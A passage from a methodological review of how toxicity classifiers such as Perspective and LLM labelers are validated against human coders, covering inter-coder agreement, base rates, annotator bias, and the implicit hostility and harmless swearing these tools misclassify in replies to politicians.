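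### Coders, parent posts and disputed labels

Agreement can depend heavily on who the coders are. Saveski and colleagues' crowd workers and González-Bustamante's two coders both applied Perspective's definition of toxicity, but the crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.32 and the two coders a kappa of 0.94. Some of that gap must come from the samples. Saveski and colleagues drew tweets at random, whereas González-Bustamante sampled evenly across Perspective's scale, so about half the tweets were toxic and many were probably clear cases. A small team that works together also tends to share coding habits that hundreds of strangers don't.

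Coders' mistakes lower a classifier's score, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the coder mislabelled the text. If 18% of replies are uncivil, and a coder overlooks one uncivil reply in five and labels one civil reply in twenty as uncivil, even a flawless classifier will score an F1 of only 0.79 against that coder's labels. Against the majority vote of three such coders, it will score 0.93, provided the coders make their mistakes independently. A team can therefore raise its published F1 considerably by paying for more labels per text.

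Researchers also choose how much context the coders see. Perspective scores a reply without its parent post, so coders who see only the reply judge the same material and will tend to agree with it more. Coders who read the parent post first are closer to the position of real readers, and they can notice a sarcastic echo that the classifier cannot detect. Zhang and colleagues' coders saw the title and body of each post, but not its images, comments or community name. The language models were given the same text, so the comparison was fair to them, but the coders' labels are a weaker guide to how members of those communities took the posts.

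Text length can cause a similar mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. This doesn't affect a 280-character tweet, but a coder who reads a long Facebook comment to the end may be reacting to an insult that Perspective never processed. If the limit already applied when Hede and colleagues tested Perspective on 200-word passages of television news, the tool scored roughly the first half of each passage while the raters read all of it. This difference could explain part of the low correlation in their study.

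Researchers should measure agreement between coders before they discuss and settle disputes, because afterwards they share one set of labels. Measured agreement also depends on which coders are compared. Although the three people who labelled Zhang and colleagues' posts were all experienced researchers of online toxicity, kappa for toxicity on posts from the communities devoted to the conflict ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 between pairs of coders, so a study with only two of them could have reported either figure.

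Researchers can then settle the disputed texts by majority vote or discussion, or they can leave them out. Leaving them out raises the classifier's score most, because the texts people disagree on are usually the hardest to classify. Saveski and colleagues' F1 rose by 0.10 that way, and Motte's macro-F1 also comes only from undisputed tweets. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to this practice in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* because people still disagree about such texts, and the classifier will still have to score them when it is used.

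### One classifier at three base rates

Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of labelled texts and measure agreement on another, as Saveski and colleagues did. If they use the same texts for both, they fit the threshold to quirks of the sample and overstate agreement. Hartmann and colleagues, however, describe thresholds in the literature as arbitrary and often unreported.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the statistics change with the base rate of incivility. The table shows how much they change for the classifier that catches 61% of uncivil replies and flags 5% of civil ones.

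| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 18% | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

F1 falls by almost half between the top row and the bottom one, although the classifier's error rates on uncivil and civil replies stay the same. Accuracy rises over the same range, to 94% at a base rate of 3%, where a program that flagged nothing would reach 97%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises slightly and then drops, so it does not make studies with different base rates comparable. A team could correctly report a precision of 0.92 from a balanced sample, then use the classifier to publish counts from a forum where 3% of replies are uncivil and nearly three in four flags are wrong.

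Recall and the false positive rate (the share of civil texts that the classifier flags) stay the same in every row. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

so a reader who has *r* and *f* can work out the precision for any base rate. The calculation assumes that the replies themselves are of the same kind. Hede and colleagues' results show how that can fail, since Perspective recognised the insults on *Hannity* much better than the mockery on *The Rachel Maddow Show*. A classifier's recall can change from one senator's replies to another's even if both senators receive the same amount of incivility.

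### Three published checks

*Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift* (Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh, 2025) examines whether posts on Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, became less toxic after the company tightened its rules in 2021. The researchers scored the posts with Perspective and, to check the tool, had two coders independently label 200 random posts. They interpret the resulting Cohen's kappa of 0.7 as substantial agreement with Perspective. But this kappa measures agreement between the two coders, so it would be 0.7 even if Perspective had contradicted both of them on every toxic post.

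Kumarswamy and colleagues already had the human labels they needed to check Perspective's scores, so they could have made the comparison in a few minutes. The check would have been rough. If one post in ten was toxic, the 200 posts would contain only about 20 toxic ones, and even the kappa between the coders would have a margin of error of about ±0.17. The researchers also set all scores below 0.5 to zero, following earlier studies, and got the same results without the threshold. Their finding that toxicity fell therefore doesn't depend on the threshold, but they give no evidence of their own that Perspective and people agree about posts on Parler.

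In *Profiling digital hate*, Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2026) tested which of Perspective's attribute scores predicted incivility and which predicted intolerance, whereas most validation studies compare one toxicity score with one human label. They had people label 4,000 English-language YouTube comments about the Israel–Hamas war by hand. The identity attack score was a strong predictor of intolerance, while the insult and profanity scores were associated with incivility. Classifying comments with these scores was somewhat less accurate than using a recent deep learning model, but Kirchmair and colleagues argue that researchers can see how the method works and that it is easier to use without technical training.

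Unlike an F1, this design can show whether the scores measure different things. If they had measured only general nastiness, all of them should have predicted both labels about equally well. The pattern suggests that Perspective distinguishes rude form from attacks on groups, and that researchers lose this distinction when they keep only the toxicity score. It also weakens the argument that no threshold can match a coder who cares about intolerance, since that argument applies only to a single score. How much it weakens the argument depends on how well the identity attack score detects intolerance that is politely expressed. The score may work well on comments about a war between two peoples, many of which attack a group by name, and less well on a respectful suggestion that citizens born abroad should lose the vote. Hede and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jew" could push harmless sentences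 over 0.5 on the toxicity score. If the identity attack score reacts in the same way, it will also raise false alarms on harmless replies that mention such groups.

Zhang and colleagues' study of AI communities is more thorough than most. Its posts concern AI rather than party politics, but its design would suit a study of political replies. The researchers labelled random samples of 382 posts from communities devoted to the conflict over AI and 384 from general AI communities. They report a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, of 0.69 for the first group. For the general communities they report only that coders agreed on 97.7% of posts, explaining that toxic posts were too rare there for a stable kappa.

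The explanation is correct, and the 97.7% is less impressive than it looks. If two coders agree on 97.7% of posts, their kappa is about 0.76 when each calls 5% of the posts toxic, 0.60 when each calls 3% toxic, and 0.22 when each calls 1.5% toxic. The same raw agreement can therefore come from good coding or from coding barely better than chance, and a single post can change the kappa noticeably. Two coders who marked every post as harmless without reading it would agree on 100%. It would have helped to know how many posts each coder called toxic and how many all three did.

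To pick a tool for the remaining 335,000 posts, Zhang and colleagues compared ten detectors with the coders' final labels on all 766 posts, 112 of which were toxic. The language model GPT-5.4-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.72. This kappa isn't directly comparable with the human coders' 0.69, which covers only the communities devoted to the conflict and measures agreement between coders before they had talked to one another. The model's kappa covers both samples and measures agreement with the labels the coders settled on afterwards.

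The model's score is probably also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same posts to choose the model and to score it. With 112 toxic posts, its recall of 0.79 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the runner-up, MiniMax-M2.5, had the same recall and an F1 of 0.73. The choice of model did affect the number of posts counted as toxic. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of its flags were right, so it would have flagged nearly twice as many posts as the human coders did. GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 8% more than the coders. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that their main comparison still held after they corrected for the detector's errors.

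### The view that there is no single human judgement to match

These checks all assume that a reply has a correct label, which careful coders can find. Many researchers now reject that assumption for toxicity and incivility, arguing that people disagree about such texts because they have different ideas of what is respectful, and that a majority vote presents one side of a dispute as fact. Disagreement is common, as the low alpha among Saveski and colleagues' crowd workers shows. A classifier could reproduce every majority label and still be wrong in the opinion of a large minority of readers.

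Gordon and colleagues worked out how much this matters for a data set of 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released, each with at least four raters. They first had to separate real differences of opinion from slips. Some raters had seen the same comment twice, so the researchers could measure how often people contradicted themselves. If a share *r* of repeated ratings disagree, the chance that any one rating departs from the rater's usual answer is

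$$p_{\text{flip}}=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

For comments that 55% to 60% of raters put on the same side, *r* was 0.291, so the chance of a slip was about 0.18. Gordon and colleagues subtracted the expected slips. If 60% of raters called a comment toxic, this adjustment raises the share to about 65%, because random slips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. They then scored a classifier against each rater's estimated usual answer instead of the majority label.

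| | Against the majority label | Against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model: AUC | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Trained model: precision | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Trained model: recall | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Perfect copy of the majority: AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Perfect copy of the majority: precision | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Perfect copy of the majority: recall | 1.00 | 0.49 |

In the lower half of the table, a program that always gave the majority's answer would have a recall of only 0.49 against individual raters, so about half of all "toxic" judgements came from raters whom the others outvoted. The trained model already had slightly higher recall than this program and almost the same AUC, so better engineering could have improved little except its precision. Gordon and colleagues made the same adjustment for tasks with clearer answers, and scores fell much less. A program that always gave the majority's answer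 still agreed with individuals 91% of the time on sorting photographs and 99.7% of the time on telling apart the meanings of a word.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated slips by another method, the ceiling rose to an AUC of 0.81 and a recall of 0.62. They also tested the adjustment on raters who had judged the same comment at least three times. It closed only about a third of the gap between the raw ratings and the raters' most frequent answers, which suggests that some slips remain in the adjusted figures and that people's real opinions differ somewhat less than the table implies.

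Gordon and colleagues' figures also matter more for some uses of a classifier than others. A moderator has to remove a reply or leave it up, and some people will object to either decision if the reply is contested. A researcher who wants the average share of people who would find replies toxic can avoid that decision by averaging the raw toxicity scores. The figures are a much greater problem for studies that apply a threshold and describe the flagged replies as uncivil.

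### Who the raters are

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) showed in *Annotators with Attitudes* that some disagreement follows raters' beliefs, whereas random disagreement would be harmless for many purposes. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Each post was vulgar, hostile to Black people or written in African American English, and none was more than one of these. Conservative raters tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did (a correlation of −0.37) and the vulgar posts more offensive (0.17). Raters who agreed with items on a psychological scale of racist beliefs were especially unlikely to call the anti-Black posts racist (−0.57).

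These correlations matter for studies that separate impoliteness from intolerance, because a more conservative panel would tend to rate swearing as more toxic and racism as less toxic. Two studies with identical instructions but politically different raters could therefore measure different things. The effects are modest, however. Political leaning accounts for about 14% of the variation between raters on the anti-Black posts and about 3% on the vulgar ones. In a larger test, with 571 posts and 173 raters, racist beliefs were still associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the link was weaker, and political leaning made no significant difference to those ratings. Neither test used replies to politicians.

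Sap and colleagues also asked whose opinions Perspective reflects. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both correlations are low, so it is safer to conclude that Perspective predicted neither group's racism ratings well.

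Judgements of incivility also vary with partisanship. In a newspaper's discussion forum, Rains and co-authors (2017) found that conservatives were less sensitive than others to incivility aimed at liberals, and that readers judged uncivil comments more extremely if the writer was a partisan. Muddiman's participants were also more lenient towards their own party's politicians, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Coders of political replies often can't avoid learning which side a writer is on, so a team whose members all share one party's outlook may label the same insult differently depending on its target. Its members would still agree closely with one another, so a high kappa would not reveal the problem.

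People's judgement of a reply can also depend on the gender of the politician who receives it. In *Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity*, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) ran experiments with politicians and citizens in the United States, Denmark, Belgium and Chile. According to Wippell's summary for the American Political Science Association, participants saw two invented Twitter exchanges, each with a politician's post and a hostile reply, and chose the more toxic one. The researchers varied the genders of the politician and the replier, and whether the reply mentioned gender. Participants judged the same message as more toxic if its target was a woman, and the difference grew if the reply mentioned gender or came from a man. The difference appeared in all four countries, among men and women, and across political ideologies.

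Another of their experiments helps to explain this. People were more likely to attribute attacks on women to prejudice or a wish to drive women out of politics, and equivalent attacks on men to policy disagreements. In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Eady compared this to how people judge the seriousness of a crime by its intent.

Perspective can't take a politician's gender into account unless the words of the reply reveal it, so it will agree better with coders who don't know the gender than with coders who do. Both kinds of coder can be right, because those who don't know the gender measure how hostile the wording is, while those who do come closer to measuring how the hostility looks to the public. Researchers who compare abuse of women and men in politics need to choose between these measures before they collect labels. The experiments don't show how often knowing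 the gender would change a yes-or-no label, because participants compared two exchanges and a small difference in severity was enough to decide the comparison.

This may help explain Jarman's finding that classifiers raised more false alarms on tweets to men. If Jarman's coders knew the legislator's gender and were more willing to excuse a harsh tweet to a man, the classifier's flag on that tweet would have counted as a false alarm. Nobody can tell from the published counts whether that happened.

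### What a codebook can settle

Conventional validation is easier to defend for blatant cases, because people differ less on them. In Sap and colleagues' test, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them only slightly less, 3.59. A study that counts only open abuse can reasonably treat its labels as facts.

Blatant cases may be a small part of what a study counts, though. Gordon and colleagues describe a collection of 24,000 tweets whose coders reportedly agreed 92% of the time. A majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% were called hate speech by every coder, so at least one coder disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that the majority called hate speech. Nearly all the agreement was about tweets that weren't labelled hate speech.

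The defenders' stronger argument is that a validation study doesn't have to measure people's reactions. Sap and colleagues deliberately gave no definition because they wanted to know how people reacted to posts. Coders using a codebook answer a narrower question. A Democrat and a Republican can agree on whether a reply accuses a senator of lying, even if they disagree about whether the accusation is fair. Researchers measuring how often legislators face such accusations don't need to know how many readers mind them.

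A written definition alone doesn't guarantee this kind of agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to make coders more consistent, and another in which volunteer Reddit moderators, despite having rules and long experience, reached a kappa of only 0.46 with one another. The higher agreement among Muddiman's two coders and Bianchi and colleagues' trained undergraduates suggests that training on examples makes more difference than the definition alone. The wording of codebook questions also matters, because coders' political views are less likely to affect their answers to "Does this contain name-calling?" than to "Is this disrespectful?"

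Coders can also agree on the same mistake. Sap and colleagues point out that raters for several older data sets had detailed definitions, yet the labels in some of those sets were still biased against African American English. High reliability shows that coders can apply the codebook consistently, but not that different coders would have chosen the same labels. This is a good reason to include coders with different politics and compare their labels before merging them.

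### What researchers should report

An adequate account of a validation study takes about a paragraph. Suppose two trained coders of differing politics read replies to state senators with the parent posts shown. They label 2,000 randomly chosen replies using a published codebook, with a kappa of 0.71 before discussion. The researchers use 500 other replies to choose a threshold of 0.6. Compared with the labels settled after discussion, the classifier correctly flags 220 of 360 uncivil replies and wrongly flags 82 of 1,640 civil ones. Readers can use these four counts to calculate precision, F1 and kappa, and to work out what precision would be if incivility were rarer, which they could not do from F1 alone.

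If the sample is stratified, researchers should also report the number of texts in each band of scores, so that others can weight the labels. Sap and colleagues recommend collecting and reporting the raters' demographics and attitudes. Releasing every rater's separate labels would be better still, because anyone could then recalculate agreement for a particular group or count the uncivil labels that came from a divided vote.

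Researchers also need to record the classifier's version, but with Perspective they often couldn't, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which other researchers rescored the texts of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic texts by 49%. A validation from before such an update is weak evidence about scores from after it, even for the same kind of reply. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the query date, the threshold and, where there is one, the version number.

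For an LLM labeler, Hartmann and colleagues ask for the model's settings and instructions, and they advise new projects to use models with downloadable weights. For Perspective, they recommend archiving the scores themselves. Once the service closes, a team can't try another threshold with only its yes-or-no labels, but it can still recalculate all of these statistics if it has stored the raw scores beside the human labels.

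## Uncivil wording that classifiers miss, and civil wording they flag

Toxicity classifiers tend to miss hostile replies that use ordinary words and to flag friendly or neutral replies that contain rude or sensitive words. The counts from a validation study don't show this pattern, only how often the classifier and the coders disagree. Both errors come largely from how the classifiers learn.

### How classifiers come to rely on words

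If a network can't distinguish two kinds of comment, training pushes it to give both the same score, the average share of raters who called them toxic. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain the phrase "thank you for your service". Twenty are sarcastic and every rater calls them toxic, while no rater objects to the rest. A network that can't detect the sarcasm minimises its training error by scoring all 1,000 at 0.02. Suppose another 1,000 comments contain the word "idiot", and 900 of them are insults that every rater calls toxic. A network that can't distinguish the harmless 100 would likewise score all 1,000 at 0.9, including "My neighbour called you an idiot, Senator, but I told him he was wrong."

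Real networks do better than this because they use the whole sentence, including clues such as "I told him he was wrong". But people reject insults in many ways, each rarer than the word "idiot", so a network needs far more examples to learn them. Scores also depend on the mix of comments in the training data. If 300 of every 1,000 replies that thank an unpopular senator are sarcastic, the same network will still score them at 0.02, and a researcher who counts flagged replies will miss all 300.

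Classifiers can learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity in the same way. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial moderation tools, examined HateXplain, a collection of posts used to test hate speech detectors. Among the HateXplain sentences that contained neutral words for minority groups, 85% were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on posts like these will tend to give a sentence a higher score if it contains the word "Muslim", whatever the rest of the sentence says.

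A better model can't remove the whole problem, because human readers also react to rude wording. In *Misreading uncivil and intolerant antiimmigration content in digital spheres* (2025), participants rated posts against immigration for incivility and intolerance. In every country studied, they judged the rude posts more intolerant than the explicitly intolerant ones. If Perspective's raters read comments in a similar way, some of its tendency to give rude words high scores came from their labels.

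### Hostile replies in ordinary words

All the invented replies in this table are hostile to the politician or to a group. Only the last contains an insult, which is misspelled.

| Kind of wording | Example | What a reader has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Brilliant work on the roads, Senator. My car's suspension is so grateful." | The writer doesn't mean the praise |
| Accusation of corruption | "How much did the paving company pay you for that vote?" | The question alleges a crime |
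| Accusation of treason | "You answer to a foreign government, Senator, not to us." | The claim is about loyalty, not foreign policy |
| Character attack without an insult | "Nobody who has worked with you would lend you their house keys." | The writer is calling the senator dishonest |
| Stereotype | "People on that side of town never look after anything, so why build them a road?" | The remark condemns a whole group |
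| Polite exclusion | "Thank you for your service, Senator. May I respectfully suggest that citizens born abroad should lose the right to vote?" | The proposal takes away a basic right |
| Coded phrase | "Let's go Brandon!" | Since 2021 the phrase has stood in for an obscene chant about Joe Biden |
| Altered spelling | "You're an 1d1ot, Senator." | The digits stand for letters |

Whether a low score for one of these replies is an error depends on the codebook. Coe, Kenski and Rains's list includes aspersions and accusations of lying, so a coder using it would probably call the house-keys reply uncivil. Papacharissi's coders would have been more concerned with the stereotype and the proposal about voting. An accusation of corruption is especially hard to classify because it may be true, and citizens need to be able to make it. Researchers who want to count such accusations have to decide for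 themselves, rather than from a toxicity score, whether a soberly worded one is needlessly disrespectful.

An audit by Rossini, who distinguishes uncivil tone from intolerant content, is the best-targeted test of such wording in political tweets. She presented it at a conference in February 2024, and Bruns (2024) summarised the talk in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*. Undergraduates coded more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration, and Rossini compared their codes with the scores of ready-made toxicity classifiers. Profanity and insults scored highest, while discrimination, hostility and character assassination scored low. Rossini concluded that existing tools mainly detect forms of incivility that may not harm democracy.

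The audit scores don't match her own division between incivility and intolerance. The scheme she used with Bianchi and colleagues for immigration tweets classes character assassination as incivility, along with profanity and insults. In the audit, however, character assassination scored low, as did the two kinds of intolerance. The scores seem to depend on whether the hostility has a distinctive vocabulary.

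The size of the gap is unknown. Bruns gives no scores, and the list of publications to July 2026 on the University of Glasgow's *Professor Patricia Rossini* page has no paper devoted to the audit. The tweets may largely be the 40,136 that Bianchi and colleagues labelled, since both projects had undergraduates code American and British tweets about immigration. If so, the audit may make the classifiers look better than they are, because Bianchi's team used Perspective to add likely toxic tweets to its sample. Discriminatory tweets with very low scores would then have been rarer in the audit than on Twitter.

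Bianchi and colleagues' own test also supports the view that what classifiers detect well depends a lot on their training labels. The existing hate speech classifiers in that test did better on discrimination than on profanity and insults, roughly the reverse of Rossini's result.

### The largest errors in a test on ordinary comments

Rossini's audit covers one political subject. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, covers a wider mix of comments and gives examples of the errors. The researchers selected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board, based on their Perspective scores. They took more from the score ranges where a pilot group had disagreed most. They recruited 17,280 Americans through a crowdsourcing site to rate the comments in sets of 20. Five people, who saw only the text,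 rated each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

The ratings correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.39, far below the 0.79 that Kim and colleagues found on Facebook comments, partly because the sample favoured contested comments. To investigate the disagreement, Kumar and colleagues converted each comment's average rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared it with the Perspective score. They took the 100 comments that Perspective had overrated most and the 100 it had underrated most, and two coders sorted them by theme.

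| Underrated by Perspective | Share | Overrated by Perspective | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people | 39% | Swearing that raters did not find toxic | 82% |
| Political messages | 17% | Negative remarks, such as "Song sucks" | 6% |
| Adult content | 11% | Negative words used for emphasis | 4% |
| Threats of violence or rape | 9% | | |

The political messages are the most relevant to replies to politicians. One told someone in capital letters that they were just like their boss and the rest of the Republican Party, and ended with the hashtag "#CLOWNS". Raters scored it 0.75 and Perspective scored it 0.48, although the hashtag makes the insult plain. So some of the political hostility that Perspective underrates is quite crude, and a better classifier could catch it without any change in the definition of toxicity.

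These percentages describe only the 200 worst errors, fewer than one in 500 of the comments that people rated, so we can't conclude that four in five of Perspective's false alarms are swearing. The comparison also mixes two scales. If all five raters call a comment "slightly toxic", its average rating is 0.25, but a perfect forecast of the share of people who see some toxicity in it would be 1. This makes Perspective look too severe on mildly rude comments. The mismatch matters less for the 100 most overrated comments, many of which raters must have found almost entirely harmless.

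Kumar and colleagues also tested the classifier that Instagram uses to warn people who are about to post something abusive. They posted 150 comments that raters had found very or extremely toxic, and only 41 triggered a warning. None of 50 harmless comments did. Two coders read the toxic comments and found no theme that explained why some had got through.

### Sentences written to avoid the usual vocabulary

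Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins (2022), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote a test set of 250 sentences, called SASS, to probe Perspective's weaknesses. Eight of its ten categories consist of hostile remarks that mostly lack rude words. One example, "We don't admit people from your race in this forum", scored only 0.36.

| Category in SASS | Average human score | Average Perspective score |
|---|---|---|
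| Exclusion | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Stereotyping | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Sarcasm | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Neutral sentences | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Harmless sentences meant to cause false alarms | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Perspective's F1 on the whole set was 0.08. That figure is weak evidence about its performance on everyday comments, because Rosenblatt and colleagues chose 15 of the 25 sentences in each hostile category from those Perspective scored below 0.5. They also assigned the human scores themselves, assuming that the writer meant harm. "You shouldn't think that way" was therefore meant to count as highly toxic, a judgement most coders of political replies would reject. The language model GPT-3 reached an F1 of 0.61 when its prompt included two labelled examples, but flagging every sentence would have given 0.84, since 72% of them counted as toxic.

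SASS is mainly of historical interest now. It showed early and clearly that Perspective could score open exclusion below ordinary swearing, but it can't show how often that happens. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues is better evidence because it used four existing collections with tens of thousands of labelled texts. It tested five commercial tools in 2024: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The labels concern hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity. Two of the collections, ToxiGen and SBIC, contain mostly implicit hate, and the other two contain mostly explicit hate.

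| Collection | Perspective: hateful texts missed | Perspective: harmless texts flagged | OpenAI: hateful texts missed | OpenAI: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written) | 75% | 1% | 33% | 6% |
| SBIC (social media posts) | 55% | 22% | 53% | 9% |
| HateXplain (short posts) | 21% | 42% | 9% | 41% |
| Civil Comments (longer comments) | 21% | 3% | 26% | 17% |

OpenAI's 33% on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the sentences are hateful, so the tool's reported accuracy of 70% and false alarm rate of 6% imply that it missed about 54% of them. Perspective still missed more. Perspective's strong result on Civil Comments may be inflated, because Jigsaw released that collection and may have trained Perspective on similar comments. For both collections, the main test used only texts on which all labellers agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases.

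Perspective flagged only a quarter of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, though among political replies it would also flag the many that are rude but tolerant.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a random 5% of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain and sorted them by cause. Of Perspective's 147 misses, 24% were implicit hate and 20% were hateful claims worded as plain descriptions. Another 8% referred to the group by a term that the tool apparently didn't recognise, which is how many coded phrases work. This last category made up 15% of the misses by Amazon's service.

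A further 8% of Perspective's misses contained positive words that seem to have lowered the score. The researchers estimated each word's influence with Shapley values, as Pendzel and colleagues did, and found that "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words that contributed most to Perspective missing hate. The courteous reply about voting opens with "Thank you for your service, Senator", so its politeness may lower its score.

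Altered spellings caused only 2% of Perspective's misses and no more than 3% of any tool's. They had been a weakness a few years earlier. Kumar and colleagues found that a swear word inserted into the middle of "nobody" scored 0.21, while the same words separated by spaces scored 0.93. The version of Perspective that Lees and colleagues described in 2022 reads raw bytes partly to handle such spellings. The low figure in the audit may also reflect how rarely altered spellings appeared in the test collections. People who expect a filter to hide their replies have more reason to use them.

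### Harmless replies in rude or sensitive words

Perspective would probably flag a grateful constituent's reply such as "Holy shit, Senator, you actually fixed the road!" Kumar and colleagues found that "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although none of the five raters thought it at all toxic. SASS includes 18 harmless sentences with swear words, and Perspective flagged all of them.

A coder who marks all vulgarity, as Coe, Kenski and Rains's list suggests, would agree with Perspective that the constituent's reply is uncivil. Motte's prompt exempts profanity that demeans nobody, so the reply would not count as uncivil under it. This error matters more in a study of abuse than in a study of coarse language, because a count of flagged replies does little to separate friendly swearing from angry swearing.

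People also repeat hostile words to object to them. "Anyone who calls our Muslim neighbours terrorists should be ashamed, Senator" defends Muslims, but two of its words can raise a toxicity score. Researchers call such replies counterspeech. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, counterspeech made up 9% of the Perspective false alarms that the researchers read, and 6% to 9% of those from the other tools. A reply that quotes an insult to report it, such as "Your staff called my mother an idiot", can also be wrongly flagged.

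Classifiers also raise false alarms over words that people use to describe themselves. "I'm a queer farmer and you have my vote" contains a word that many people once used only as a slur, and "queer" was among the words that contributed most to Perspective's false alarms on ToxiGen. None of Perspective's false alarms in the sample fell into the category for reclaimed slurs, compared with 10% for OpenAI's tool. But 23% of Perspective's fell into a broader category for harmless uses of slurs, and the two categories may be hard to tell apart. The two people who coded the errors agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.61 for false alarms.

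Jigsaw's own evaluations showed that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, according to a 2026 review of the tool by Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw published the result and changed the model, which seems to have helped. In the 2025 audit, neutral sentences with identity words made up 6% of Perspective's false alarms, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four tools. The change didn't remove the problem, which Hede and colleagues found with words such as "Muslim" and "feminism" in television news.

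The researchers also tested identity words by replacing a word for a minority group with its majority counterpart, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged, and comparing the two scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised scores by only 0.05, although it refers to many of the same people. A senator who speaks about gay rights will draw more replies that contain "gay", including supportive ones, and a 0.24 increase could push some of those replies over a threshold. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective also overrates the toxicity of whole varieties of language, including German.

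Some apparent errors in these tests are errors in the labels. Researchers who read Perspective's false alarms thought that 13% were hateful after all, and couldn't decide about another 11%. They thought that 11% of its misses were not hateful, and were uncertain about another 12%. Almost a quarter of the errors therefore don't clearly count against the tool.

### Errors that language models still make

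Researchers can tell an LLM labeler that friendly swearing is civil and that a courteous proposal to take away someone's vote is not, so it should avoid many of these mistakes. Recent evidence suggests that LLM labelers avoid some but still make others. The most useful evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read the errors that GPT-5.4-mini made on their 766 labelled Reddit posts about AI.

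| Human label | Posts | Model's errors | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 112 | 24 missed | Sarcasm or mild derision (10 posts) |
| Not toxic | 654 | 32 flagged | Profanity or strong words about AI products (13 posts) |

The other false alarms included posts that quoted hostile remarks, made jokes or reported harassment. These are largely the same kinds of error that Perspective makes, though there were far fewer than one might expect from SASS. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts. Correcting its judgements of just the 23 posts in the last column would have raised its F1 from 0.76 to about 0.86.

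The instructions may explain some of the errors. Zhang and colleagues told the model that criticism of AI companies isn't toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting, but a reader could reasonably think that swearing at a product is rude. A rule about swearing at things rather than people might have prevented some of the 13 false alarms. The equivalent for replies to politicians would be a rule about swearing at a bill. Sarcasm is harder to fix with a rule because the model first has to detect it. With only 24 misses, the share due to sarcasm or mild derision could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths. The posts also aren't political replies. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, so larger and newer ones may do better.

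Instructions can make a large difference to how a model rates accusations. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used GPT-4.1 to rate about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries on a scale from 0 to 3. Their prompt instructed the model to treat accusations of lying, corruption, betrayal and treason as uncivil. A politician can make these accusations without a rude word, which may be one reason Perspective agreed so poorly with Gervais, Dye and Chin's coders on tweets by members of Congress. The study covers politicians' own posts, but researchers could give a model the same instruction for replies. That would mean counting a citizen's sober accusation that a senator took a bribe as uncivil, whether or not it is true.

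The figures for polite intolerance are older. GPT-4 found only 42% of the intolerant tweets in Pendzel and colleagues' test. Models have improved since, but researchers still treat the problem as open. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026), a study of posts on X about the 2024 US election, warns that its automated labels may misread sarcasm, coded language and references to identity, and treats the labels as proxies that need human checks.

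When researchers filter replies by toxicity score before giving them to a language model, some hostile replies never reach the model. Lee and Kim's cut-off of 0.578 for YouTube comments would have excluded the "#CLOWNS" message that Kumar and colleagues' raters found very toxic. The same filter would let through a delighted constituent's swearing, but the model could then classify it as attacking nobody.

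## What the text of a single reply leaves out

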